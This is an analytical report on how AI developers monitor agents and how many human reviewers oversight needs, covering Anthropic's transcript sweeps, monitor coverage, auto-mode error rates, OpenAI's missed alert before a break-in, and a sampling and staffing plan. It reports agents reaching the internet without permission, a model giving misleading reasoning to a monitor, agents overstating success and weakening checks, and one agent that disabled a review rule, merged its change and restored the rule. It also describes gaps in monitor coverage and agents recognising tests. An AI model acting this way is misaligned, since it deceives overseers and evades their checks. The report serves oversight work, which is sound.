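| Stage | Transcripts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| First scan | 481 million | A search for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses |
| Second scan | 9.2 million (1.9%) | Review by Claude |
| Result | Four incidents | Close analysis by researchers, so far of three incidents |

Reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken about 767,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 380 people. Five minutes is optimistic, because the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In its description of the sweep, Anthropic doesn't give the number of transcripts that Claude passed on to human reviewers, or the number that the reviewers rejected. It reports only that the sweep found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones.

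The sweep found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that missed half of all incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 16. The sweep's designers already knew what these incidents looked like, so the sweep may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones. A search for web addresses also can't find an agent that does damage without leaving the company's network.

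The 481 million transcripts came from sources such as security research, other tests and training environments, so they provide no estimate of how often Claude misbehaves when customers use it.

### Contractor chats that no check recorded

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed that its bioweapon classifiers blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. These classifiers are automated checks meant to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Reviewers therefore had an empty queue for eleven months, which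 could easily have been mistaken for a sign that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic could check afterwards only because it had kept the conversations. It had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content:

| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards (red-teaming) | 378 |
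| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. At ten minutes each, these 92 transcripts would take one person about 15 hours, or two working days, to read, whereas reading everything the scan covered would have been impossible.

About 95% of the flags came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Many of these flags were probably correct if the standard is harmful content, but staff confirmed none as misuse by someone with bad intentions.

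The weakest part of the review is the red-teaming group. The Next Web notes that, by Anthropic's account, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. Such a person could easily have hidden among the transcripts that were easiest to explain away. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts, and even if none of those was a problem, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been. Reading the other 348 would have taken about 58 hours, which seems little time given how serious the risk is.

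The review also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic argues that real help with a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks, and most of the conversations were short. This is a reasonable argument against one kind of miss, but it doesn't replace testing the scan with planted conversations. The company also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. It raised its February risk assessment, which had not considered these platforms, from "very low" to "low".

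A developer can look back only as far as its logs go. Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because it can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. That would help reviewers with customers whose data was not previously stored. But if staff discovered an eleven-month gap in their review of customer traffic, they could check only the last month of it.

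### How much traffic the monitors read

Even when logging works, a monitor may read only a small sample. Ai.rud.is lists the share of Anthropic's internal traffic that its offline monitors, which read transcripts after the event, covered at the time of the August report:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
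| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor for the first two rows reads only the model's output, while the one for the other three also reads the prompt. According to the site, all the incidents in cybersecurity tests happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

The effect of a 0.2% sample depends on whether the monitor samples whole sessions or single actions. Sampling sessions leaves 499 out of 500 unchecked, while sampling actions would check about four actions in an attack of 2,000. If the monitor flags half of the harmful actions it checks, four checks give it a 94% chance of raising at least one flag. If it flags only 1% of them, the chance is about 4%. Sampling actions can therefore work well for long agent sessions, but only if the monitor detects harmful actions when it checks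 them.

A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, questions the company's argument that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, since Anthropic found the July incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. That objection is fair, although the misses were not entirely due to detection errors, because the monitors never processed those sessions.

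Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents, which closes much of the gap but gives reviewers more work. If monitoring 0.2% of some traffic produced 10 flags a week, monitoring all of it would produce about 5,000. Unless researchers read far more than their usual 50 or so sessions a week, the software that filters flags before researchers see them will have to discard nearly all the new ones, and its mistakes will matter more.

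### How accurate automated judges are

Anthropic tested its existing checks on the three incidents it first disclosed. Its cyber classifiers look for prohibited hacking. Auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, judges each action before the agent carries it out.

| Check | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
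| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Would have flagged the incident |

The cyber classifiers appear to perform best, but this result shows little about how well they distinguish harmful activity from harmless activity. They triggered almost as soon as they processed the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, and flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. They would probably stop most harmless exercises too. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers or auto mode in its cybersecurity tests because both flag so much.

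Mythos 5's reasoning included misleading talk of a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the offline monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. But removing the reasoning everywhere would make the monitor miss the internal research model's incident. The monitor caught that incident largely because the model had described the harm, and didn't flag the actions themselves. Running both versions and accepting a flag from either would catch all three incidents, but it would produce two sets of false alarms.

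#### Errors on real and synthetic cases

Mbgsec (2026), a blog, reproduces Anthropic's figures for the first stage of auto mode, a fast filter. The filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The synthetic cases may have been easier, but the difference could also be partly due to chance, because with only 52 real cases, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

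A false-positive rate of 8.5% would be too high if a person had to judge every flag, because an agent that takes 200 actions in an afternoon would interrupt its user about 17 times. Auto mode instead refuses the flagged action, explains why and lets the agent try something else. It asks the user only after three refusals in a row. Assuming false flags are independent, three false refusals in a row would happen only about once in 1,600 tries, even if every first-stage flag led to a refusal. They will be more common in practice, because an agent blocked from doing something legitimate will probably try something similar.

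This rule also reduces real warnings. At the 66% rate for Mythos 5, three refusals in a row would come quickly. At the 7% rate for the internal research model, the chance that any given three consecutive actions are all refused is about 1 in 2,900, so the user might never have received a warning.

#### Agreement with people

Developers can check an automated judge by having people assess the same transcripts. For a test that scored biased reasoning, Anthropic says only that the scores "seemed well calibrated" when people reviewed individual transcripts. A number would be more useful, but the simplest one, how often the judge and people agree, can mislead when problems are rare.

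Suppose experts find severe misbehaviour in 20 of 1,000 sessions. A judge that flags 20 sessions, 10 of them correctly, makes 10 false flags and misses 10 cases, so it agrees with the experts on 98% of sessions. A judge that never flags anything also agrees on 98%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.49 for the first judge and zero for the second. Precision and sensitivity are the most useful figures for planning a review, and both are 50% for the first judge.

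Researchers who examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions in 2026 worked hard to avoid false flags. They wrote detailed rules for two kinds of misbehaviour: overstating success and weakening the checks on the agent's own work. After Claude Opus 5 applied the rules to 100 random sessions, the researchers read the cases it called severe and revised the rules. They also compared its verdicts with a small human-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different developer, then made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

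In the public part of the data, the judge found severe weakening of checks in 1.9% of sessions and severe overstatement in 1.8%. The precautions make these flags more credible but provide little information about what the judge missed. The second model challenged only severe verdicts, so it couldn't catch severe cases that the first model had missed. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, far too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. The researchers also found that lies by omission were hard to detect, since the judge has to search the entire transcript to confirm that something is missing.

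One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, perhaps because that user's projects had explicit rules about review. The 1.9% rate might therefore be quite different for other users. If it held for a deployment with a million sessions a day, reviewers would face 19,000 severe cases daily, or nearly 3,200 hours of reading at ten minutes each. Better precision wouldn't reduce this workload, because the estimate already excludes false alarms. An operator would have to fix the common causes of these cases or decide which ones a person needs to see.

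### Code review

Many software teams already require a person to approve each change before it goes live, so code review is one of the oldest human checks on coding agents. The number of changes can now grow faster than the number of reviewers. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production software.

Suppose ten developers each submit three changes a day, and each change takes a colleague 20 minutes to review. That makes ten hours of reviewing a day, or one hour per developer. If agents help them submit eight changes each, reviewing takes nearly 27 hours, or about 2.7 hours per developer. The developers will feel pressure to approve changes after a quick look, even if the agents' code is no worse than their own.

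Some changes never reach a reviewer. In one of the 8,600 sessions, an agent turned off the rule requiring an approving review, merged its change and then restored the rule, so the settings would have looked normal afterwards. In other severe cases, agents decided that a change was too small to need the full process, sometimes despite explicit instructions. A bank would not let a model's owner decide alone how much validation the model needs, and agents have a similar conflict of interest when they choose which of their own changes to submit for review. Denying agents permission to change the rules prevents this more reliably than asking reviewers to watch for it.

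Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before merging them. This can reduce the workload for human reviewers, but they may check less carefully when they see an automated approval.

### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on training environments, the simulated tasks from which its models learn. Automated monitors had flagged environments that were broken or let a model earn its reward by cheating. In some cases reviewers took these flags for false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

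The reviewers were under pressure because a person had to decide every flagged case, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. In the million-session example, by contrast, fewer than 1% of flags are real, so a high rate of false alarms may not explain why reviewers dismissed flags here. Lack of time is at least as plausible, but the company doesn't say how many flags reviewers dismissed or how many of those dismissals were wrong.

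These misses can do serious damage. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations it behaved much worse than the company's released models. Wrongly dismissing a single flag probably does less damage than training on 80 flawed environments, but the model keeps learning from the flagged environment until someone looks again.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should reduce wrong dismissals but will make each review longer. If a dismissal that used to take five minutes now takes 20, a reviewer who handled 80 flags a day can handle about 20. The company also wants to make its monitors more precise, which could offset some of the extra work. Reviewing a random sample of dismissed flags a second time would add less work, and it would measure the rate of wrong dismissals, which Anthropic has not published.

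### OpenAI's alert of June 27

OpenAI's responders had a warning two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives enough dates to trace how staff handled the signals:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using an unintended message board and reaching the internet without permission | No escalation to incident leaders that OpenAI describes |
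| June 27 | A security tool reported suspicious scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a security test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal service failed | Responders found a serious compromise, took the service offline and made repairs |
| July 7 | – | Security tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | – | The Hugging Face break-in took place |
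| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity | Responders investigated and made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The staff on call in June investigated the alert and correctly identified its source, but they may have been wrong to treat the source as a sufficient explanation. In a test of hacking skills, almost any suspicious activity can be attributed to the test, whether or not the agent is staying within its limits. Under the odds formula, an explanation that fits harmless and harmful cases equally well leaves the odds unchanged. It would have been more useful to ask whether the test's design allowed this particular activity.

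OpenAI acknowledges, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company doesn't say how many similar alerts responders had correctly let pass. If security tests set off a network alert every day, letting one more test continue was understandable. Even so, delaying a test does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so even a small chance of serious trouble would have justified a pause under the rule that sets thresholds by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed incidents.

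The signals were also more informative together than alone. One team knew about the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. But the leaders responsible for detecting incidents were unaware of the board or its significance when they made repairs in early July. The FDA had the same difficulty with hospital beds, where the pattern appeared only after someone analysed many reports together. If the June responders had seen the May observation beside their own alert, they might have been less willing to accept an innocent explanation.

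Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in. Security tests stopped briefly in July and resumed after the repairs, and the agents then found a different weakness. A pause helps only if the people who order it learn enough to make restarting safe.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

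Under the rule, responders should pause a test when in doubt. In June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. But the rule's effect depends on what counts as a false positive. The June alert correctly identified a network scan, and responders had an apparently innocent explanation for it. If they can call a flag false because the activity came from a security test, the same alert could lead to the same decision today.

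The hours lost to unnecessary pauses under the rule depend on how many false alarms responders can rule out in time. Suppose monitors send 100 severe alerts a month, of which two are real, and responders never dismiss a real one. Suppose also that an unnecessary pause lasts six hours on average.

| False alarms ruled out within 30 minutes | Unnecessary pauses a month | Hours lost | Share of pauses that are justified |
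|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| 70% | 29 | 174 | 6% |
| 20% | 78 | 468 | 2.5% |

In the middle row, the rule makes sense if stopping a real incident early is worth more than about 15 unnecessary pauses. OpenAI would probably accept that trade after what happened in July. The bottom row would be harder to defend for minor problems, but the rule applies only to the most severe alerts. The table also shows that better tools for investigating alerts can save as much time as a more precise monitor. A responder who can immediately see which actions a test permits will rule out many more false alarms in half an hour.

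Bursts of alerts are the worst case. If a faulty monitor update sends four responders alerts on 20 tests at once, and each alert takes 15 minutes to rule out, they can clear eight before the deadline. The other 12 tests have to stop. Stopping them is safer than letting them continue with their alerts unread, but it means pauses will be most common when responders are busiest.

Keeping someone on call around the clock takes more people than handling the alerts. It requires 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. If the safety, security and research teams each keep someone on call, they need about 13 people in total, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Handling the 100 alerts would take each team at most 50 hours a month. People on call can do other work between alerts, so the real workload is lower, but a team of two can't provide this cover for long.

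Frequent unnecessary pauses could also weaken the rule. Researchers whose work keeps stopping may press responders to declare false alarms sooner, or managers to page people about fewer alerts. The alarm experiments also showed that people respond less to alarms that are usually wrong. OpenAI could watch for this by having someone outside the response team recheck a random sample of the alerts that responders dismiss.

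OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test on an incident it already understood, and doesn't say how many false pages the monitoring produces. Staff had already received a warning from a different tool two weeks earlier, so the new rule may matter more than the earlier page.

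### Figures missing from developers' reports

Anthropic and OpenAI describe what their checks caught or would have caught, but not what share of all their flags turned out to be real, which is the figure an operator would most want. Without it, readers can't tell whether a monitor that catches every known incident also raises five false alarms a week or 5,000.

The accounts give equally little detail about staffing. Anthropic's 50 weekly sessions would occupy little more than one full-time researcher if each took an hour, or ten if each took a day. OpenAI doesn't say how many people carry the pager or how often it goes off. An operator that wanted to copy either arrangement would have to guess how much staff time it needs.

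GovAI recommends that developers report the share of model outputs they monitor in each kind of deployment, and the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer. These figures would help outsiders judge how much a pipeline misses. To plan staffing, an operator would also need the number of flags at each stage, how long each flag takes to review, and how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first.

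Developers also choose which incidents to describe. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August risk report, with access to internal documents, messages and code. In 24 minutes, the model produced several criticisms that the company published and accepted as fair. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment. An AI model is hardly an independent reviewer of its own developer, as the model pointed out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not.

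Reporting incidents openly can also make a company look worse than its competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report incidents begin when a company knows about them, and that finding out is expensive. Anthropic reported four incidents because it searched its old transcripts, and a developer that never searched would have had none to report.

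## Sampling, triage and staffing for an AI deployment: a worked plan

Since developers publish so few staffing figures, an operator has to work out its own review plan. Take the deployment with a million sessions a day, 100 of them bad, and two automated checks whose errors are independent. The checks sort each day's sessions like this:

| Group | Sessions a day | Bad sessions | Share that are bad |
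|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both checks | 285 | 85.5 | 30% |
| Flagged by the first check, dismissed by the second | 9,804 | 4.5 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Never flagged | 989,911 | 10 | 1 in 99,000 |

People read all 285 flags that pass both checks. A real operator would have to use random samples to estimate how many bad sessions the other two groups contain.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen sessions and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad sessions were p, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)^n. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, the true share is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

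The limit is a share, so the number of bad cases it allows depends on the size of the group. If reviewers check 1,000 dismissed flags and find them all harmless, at most 0.3% of dismissed flags are bad, or about 29 a day. The same result for 1,000 never-flagged sessions also gives a limit of 0.3%, but that allows nearly 3,000 bad sessions a day. To lower the limit to 100 a day, reviewers would have to read 29,700 never-flagged sessions without finding a bad one, which would take 4,950 hours at ten minutes each.

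The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise a bad session when they read one. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, the limit of 29 a day rises to 42. Inserted test cases can provide a rough estimate of this correction.

### Dividing the reviews between groups

The best way to divide the reviews depends on their purpose. If the aim is to find bad sessions, all the reviews should go to dismissed flags, where reviewers find one bad session per 363 hours of reading, compared with one per 16,500 hours or so among never-flagged sessions.

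If the aim is to estimate the total number of misses, nearly all the reviews should go the other way. The most precise estimate comes from dividing reviews in proportion to this quantity:

√(sessions in the group × bad sessions in the group)

Group size times standard deviation is about 210 for dismissed flags and 3,146 for never-flagged sessions, so the most precise estimate of the total would come from spending 94% of the reviews on never-flagged sessions. That group is so large that it accounts for most of the uncertainty about the total. Even with this split, 3,600 reviews a month would give an estimate with a standard error of about 56 bad sessions a day, when the true figure is 14.5. An operator with a normal budget can't measure the total well, so it makes more sense to put most reviews where they can give a usable answer.

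Risk scores help with this because they let an operator review sessions scored just below the flagging threshold, as banks do in "below-the-line" testing. In the bell-curve model of scores, the 20,000 sessions just below the first check's threshold contain about 5.8 of the 10 bad sessions that it never flagged. That is about 1 in 3,400, so reviewing one of these sessions is nearly 30 times as likely to find a bad one as reviewing a randomly chosen never-flagged session. With real scores, fewer of the missed sessions may fall just below the threshold.

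With 120 sample reviews a day, a reasonable split might be:

| Group | Sessions a day | Reviews a day | Bad sessions expected in a month's sample | Upper limit if the month's sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed flags | 9,804 | 60 | 0.8 | 16 a day |
| Just below the first threshold | 20,000 | 40 | 0.35 | 50 a day |
| All other sessions | 970,000 | 20 | 0.003 | 4,850 a day |

The 20 reviews in the last row are meant to catch a gross failure, such as a whole type of misconduct that the first check doesn't cover, and will almost never find an isolated bad session. If 1% of these sessions were bad, a month's sample would almost certainly include at least one.

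#### Weighting the results

Reviewers read dismissed flags at a much higher rate than other sessions, so each find has to count according to the number of sessions it represents. For each group, the estimate is:

bad sessions a day = sessions a day × bad sessions found / sessions reviewed

Each bad session found among the month's 1,800 dismissed flags represents about 5 bad sessions a day. Each one found just below the threshold represents about 17 a day, and each one found in the remaining 970,000 sessions represents about 1,600 a day. The overall estimate is the sum of the estimates for the three groups.

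Skipping the weighting can make the estimate far too high. Suppose the month's 3,600 reviews find one bad session, and it is among the dismissed flags. Treating all 3,600 as a simple random sample would give an estimate of 278 missed bad sessions a day, about 50 times the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate of 5 a day should still be reported with its upper limits, because the samples from the other two groups, though they contained no bad sessions, are consistent with many more.

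### Pinterest's daily sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run at Pinterest for over a year and estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. A language model labels the sampled items, and each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so if two items have the same number of views but one was twice as likely to be sampled, that one counts half as much.

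At the same labelling budget, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. The estimate can be unbiased even if the score is inaccurate. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but its confidence interval became 63% wider.

Sampling that relies too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In another simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the plain score, because a few items with tiny chances of selection then had very large weights. The plan for the million sessions has the same weakness in its last row, where one mistaken verdict would add 1,600 bad sessions a day to the estimate. Pinterest handles suspicious rises by labelling the same items again and sending the most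 influential ones to experts before accepting the result. An operator should likewise get a second verdict on any find with such a large weight.

A language model can read far more sessions than people can, but its false positives are a serious problem when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are of violating content and a model used as a labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the measured violations are false. They can correct for this by subtracting the known error rate. But among never-flagged AI sessions, the same labeller would produce about 100 false positives for each real violation, and a small mistake in the estimated error rate would be larger than the violation rate being measured.

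It is safer to have people check every session that the model marks. If the model reads 100,000 never-flagged sessions a month, people would have to check about 101, which takes 17 hours. If they confirm none as bad, the upper limit for the never-flagged group is about 30 bad sessions a day. Without the model, the same 17 hours would cover only about 100 random sessions. The limit of 30 assumes that the model catches every bad session. If it shares the first check's blind spots and catches only a third of what that check missed, the limit is 90.

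Pinterest's precision also depends on counting many violations. For one policy, the system can detect a 5% week-to-week change with 10,000 labels a day. By the paper's formulas, this takes roughly 900 violations in each day's sample. The AI plan should produce about one find a month, so it can reveal a collapse in the checks' performance but not a gradual decline.

### Following up a lead

A reviewer who finds an agent deleting shared files will want to read similar sessions until the pattern is clear or there are no more leads. This is a sensible way to investigate, but the rule of three doesn't apply to sessions chosen this way, because it requires a random sample of a size chosen in advance.

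*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that stays valid when the auditor uses earlier results to choose each case and decide when to stop. The test works like a series of bets. Suppose an operator claims that no sizeable kind of session is bad more than 1% of the time, but a reviewer suspects the rate is 10% for sessions in which an agent can delete shared files. The reviewer starts with a stake of 1. Each bad session multiplies the stake by 10 (0.10 / 0.01), and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.91 (0.90 / 0.99).

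If two of the first 18 sessions are bad, the stake reaches about 22. If the operator's claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the reviewer continues, so the reviewer can reject the claim. The reviewer may switch to another kind of session at any point, but has to choose the kind before seeing the result and then draw a session of that kind at random.

The method can show that a problem exists but can't estimate how common it is across the deployment, so auditors have to keep its findings out of the weighted estimate. Finding nothing also proves little if the auditor searched badly. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems that had a real weakness.

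Their experiments looked for weak groups that made up at least 5% of cases. Such a group would have 50,000 sessions a day in the example deployment, so even if it contained all 100 bad sessions, only 0.2% of its sessions would be bad. An auditor would have to search much smaller groups, defined by the tools an agent can use or the permissions it has. The theory allows this, but there are many more small groups to search.

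### Ranking the flags

The 285 flags that pass both checks will probably include everything from a rude answer to data theft. Two questions should decide the order of review: how bad the harm would be, and whether anyone can still stop or reverse it. The numbers and time limits here are assumptions:

| Kind of flag | Example | Flags a day | First look within | If nobody has looked by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
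| Severe, still under way | An agent is copying customer records to an outside server | 5 | 30 minutes | Pause the agent |
| Severe, already finished | An agent deleted a shared database overnight | 20 | 4 hours | Withdraw the permission it used |
| Minor, continuing | An agent keeps retrying a blocked login | 60 | 1 day | Block the action |
| Minor, already finished | An agent overstated what it had tested | 200 | 3 days | Close as unread |

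The 30-minute limit resembles OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts. The limit is useful only if the checks run while the session is still open, because the customer records would already be gone by the time a nightly scan ran. Within each row, reviewers should start with the flags most likely to be real.

The default action keeps an agent from continuing just because the review queue is long. It should do less harm than it prevents, so the plan pauses an agent over suspected data theft but not over an overstated test result. Staff can close minor flags unread as long as they record them as unread rather than as false alarms.

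#### Duplicates

Suppose a software update causes 600 extra flags in one day, all apparently for the same harmless retry. Reading them all would take 100 hours. Reviewers could instead treat them as one case and read a random 30, which would take five hours. If all 30 are the same retry, then by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the 600, or 60 flags, could still be something else. That risk is acceptable if a missed flag would be only a minor problem. If one of the flags might be a break-in, reviewers need a larger sample or an automatic test for anything that differs from the pattern.

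Operators should also reopen the case when an agent does something new, rather than block repeat alerts for 90 days as U.S. Bank did. They should store every flag in the case and count flags and cases separately, because grouping can hide the size of a problem, as the FDA's summary reports did.

#### Reasons for closing a flag

Reviewers should choose from a short list of reasons, because each calls for a different repair:

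- False alarm: the log doesn't show the problem, so engineers may need to improve the check.
- Correct but permitted: a named person had authorised the action, so the check may need access to the list of permissions.
- Duplicate: the flag belongs to a case that is already open.
- Undetermined: the log doesn't contain enough to decide, so the operator may need to record more.
- Unread: the time limit passed.

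A reviewer who closes a flag as permitted should also record who or what authorized the action. A note that it came from a security test would not be enough, as OpenAI's June alert showed. At one minute each, notes on 285 flags a day take less than five hours.

### How many people it takes

At ten minutes each, 285 flags take 47.5 hours to review. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the operator needs about eight reviewers. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes and 20% of the first check's false alarms get through, there are 2,085 flags and the operator needs about 58 reviewers. The operator should therefore measure this overlap on a few days of real traffic before hiring anyone.

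Reading the flags is only part of the work:

| Work | Sessions a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from both checks | 285 | 47.5 |
| Random samples | 120 | 20 |
| Second opinions | 106 | 17.7 |
| Total | 511 | 85.2 |

A second reviewer checks about 86 flags that the first reviewer confirmed and a random 20 of the 200 they dismissed. If second reviewers reverse no dismissals in a month, first reviewers are probably wrongly dismissing no more than about one flag a day.

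All three kinds of work should go into one queue without labels. Reviewers would rightly expect to find nothing in a separate queue of random samples. In the combined queue, about a third of sessions are bad, so reviewers have a reason to read each one properly. Second readers shouldn't see the first verdict or know that they are second readers.

The total of 85.2 hours would fully occupy just over 14 reviewers, but the queue keeps growing if reviewers have no spare time. Seventeen reviewers would supply 102 hours and be busy about 84% of the time. The deployment runs every day, while an employee might work 220 days a year, so keeping 17 on duty each day takes about 28 employees. They would need to work in shifts, since the 30-minute limit applies at night too. Covering one post around the clock takes about five of the 28.

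If the checks' errors are correlated, the same calculation gives about 70 reviewers on duty and 116 on the payroll. Improving the second check could therefore save more than 80 salaries and is probably the best investment in the plan.

Seventeen reviewers have about 17 spare hours a day, so 100 extra hours of review would take them six days to clear. Suspending the random samples and second opinions would shorten this to two days, but it would leave the operator without a measure of missed cases just when something has changed. Engineers who have trained as reviewers and can join for a few days are a better reserve.

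Investigating a serious incident needs a separate budget. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in API credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as those used in the attack. An operator that wants an independent investigation should pay for it, and perhaps choose a different supplier's model to do the reading.

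### When the queue overflows

Suppose a new version of the AI model changes the traffic, the two checks start making the same mistakes, and the daily flags jump from 285 to 2,085. After samples and second opinions, the 17 reviewers have time for about 386 flags. Some 1,700 a day would go unread. The operator can flag less, hire more reviewers or slow the deployment:

| Response | Takes effect | Flagged bad sessions that people read | Main cost |
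|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the second check's threshold | The same day | 66 of 85 | Nobody reads the other 19 |
| Add reviewers | After months of hiring and training | 85 of 85 | 47 more on duty, about 78 more on the payroll |
| Cut all traffic by 81% | The same day | 16 of 16 | Users lose over 800,000 sessions a day |

The figure of 66 assumes that the second check's scores follow bell curves. Raising the threshold is the cheapest response. As with U.S. Bank's capped alerts, staffing then determines what people read, but here the operator keeps sampling what it dismissed. A bank that runs such tests and acts on the results has a defensible policy, at least for a while.

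By hiring more reviewers, the operator would find 19 more bad sessions a day than with the higher threshold, but this would take about 1,700 extra reviews, or roughly 90 reviews (15 hours) for each additional bad session. An organisation that thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should hire. But new reviewers would arrive months later, and the next model may have changed the traffic again by then, so the operator should first try to repair the second check.

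Slowing the deployment is the only response that also reduces the number of bad sessions. Cutting all traffic would usually be disproportionate, but an operator can often slow just the part that causes trouble. If most of the new flags come from agents with permission to delete files, the operator can withdraw that permission until reviewers catch up. If the harm is irreversible, the operator should act before the queue overflows, because a higher threshold would let some harmful actions through and new staff would review them too late.

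A workable order is to raise the threshold for minor flags on the first day, then restrict any permission that leads to severe flags reviewers can't reach in time, and start hiring if the overflow lasts longer than the repair is expected to take.

### Where the borrowed practices fit badly

AI models change much faster than credit models, patients or medical devices. A month's sample of 1,800 dismissed flags gives a limit of 16 bad sessions a day, but if the supplier replaces the model after two weeks, only 840 of those reviews concern the new version and the limit rises to 35. The operator should start a new count with each version and sample more heavily in the first days after a release. Pinterest runs the old and new versions of its risk score side by side when it updates the score, and the operator could easily do the same. Validating a check once a year, as a bank might for a highly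 material model, would be far too infrequent.

An AI system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being watched or tested. A credit model can't do this, so a bank can expect a model that passes validation to work the same way in use. If an AI agent can recognise a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves with real users. Sampling sessions at random after they finish partly avoids this problem, because the sampling leaves nothing in the session for the agent to notice. The protection disappears if the agent can read the monitoring code or work out which kinds of traffic go unread. Inserted test cases still measure reviewers' performance, but staged misconduct may be easier to spot than real misconduct.

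Privacy is a harder constraint here than in most of the settings these practices come from. Pinterest's labeller sees content and metadata rather than users' identities, and its labels never lead to action against anyone. A session with an AI assistant may contain medical details or company secrets. Under the plan, people read about 21,900 never-flagged sessions a year, of which perhaps four are bad. Removing names before review helps, and so does screening with software first and showing people only what it marks. If some customers' contracts forbid any reading, the operator should report what share of traffic the estimate leaves out, since people with something to hide may prefer to be in that share.

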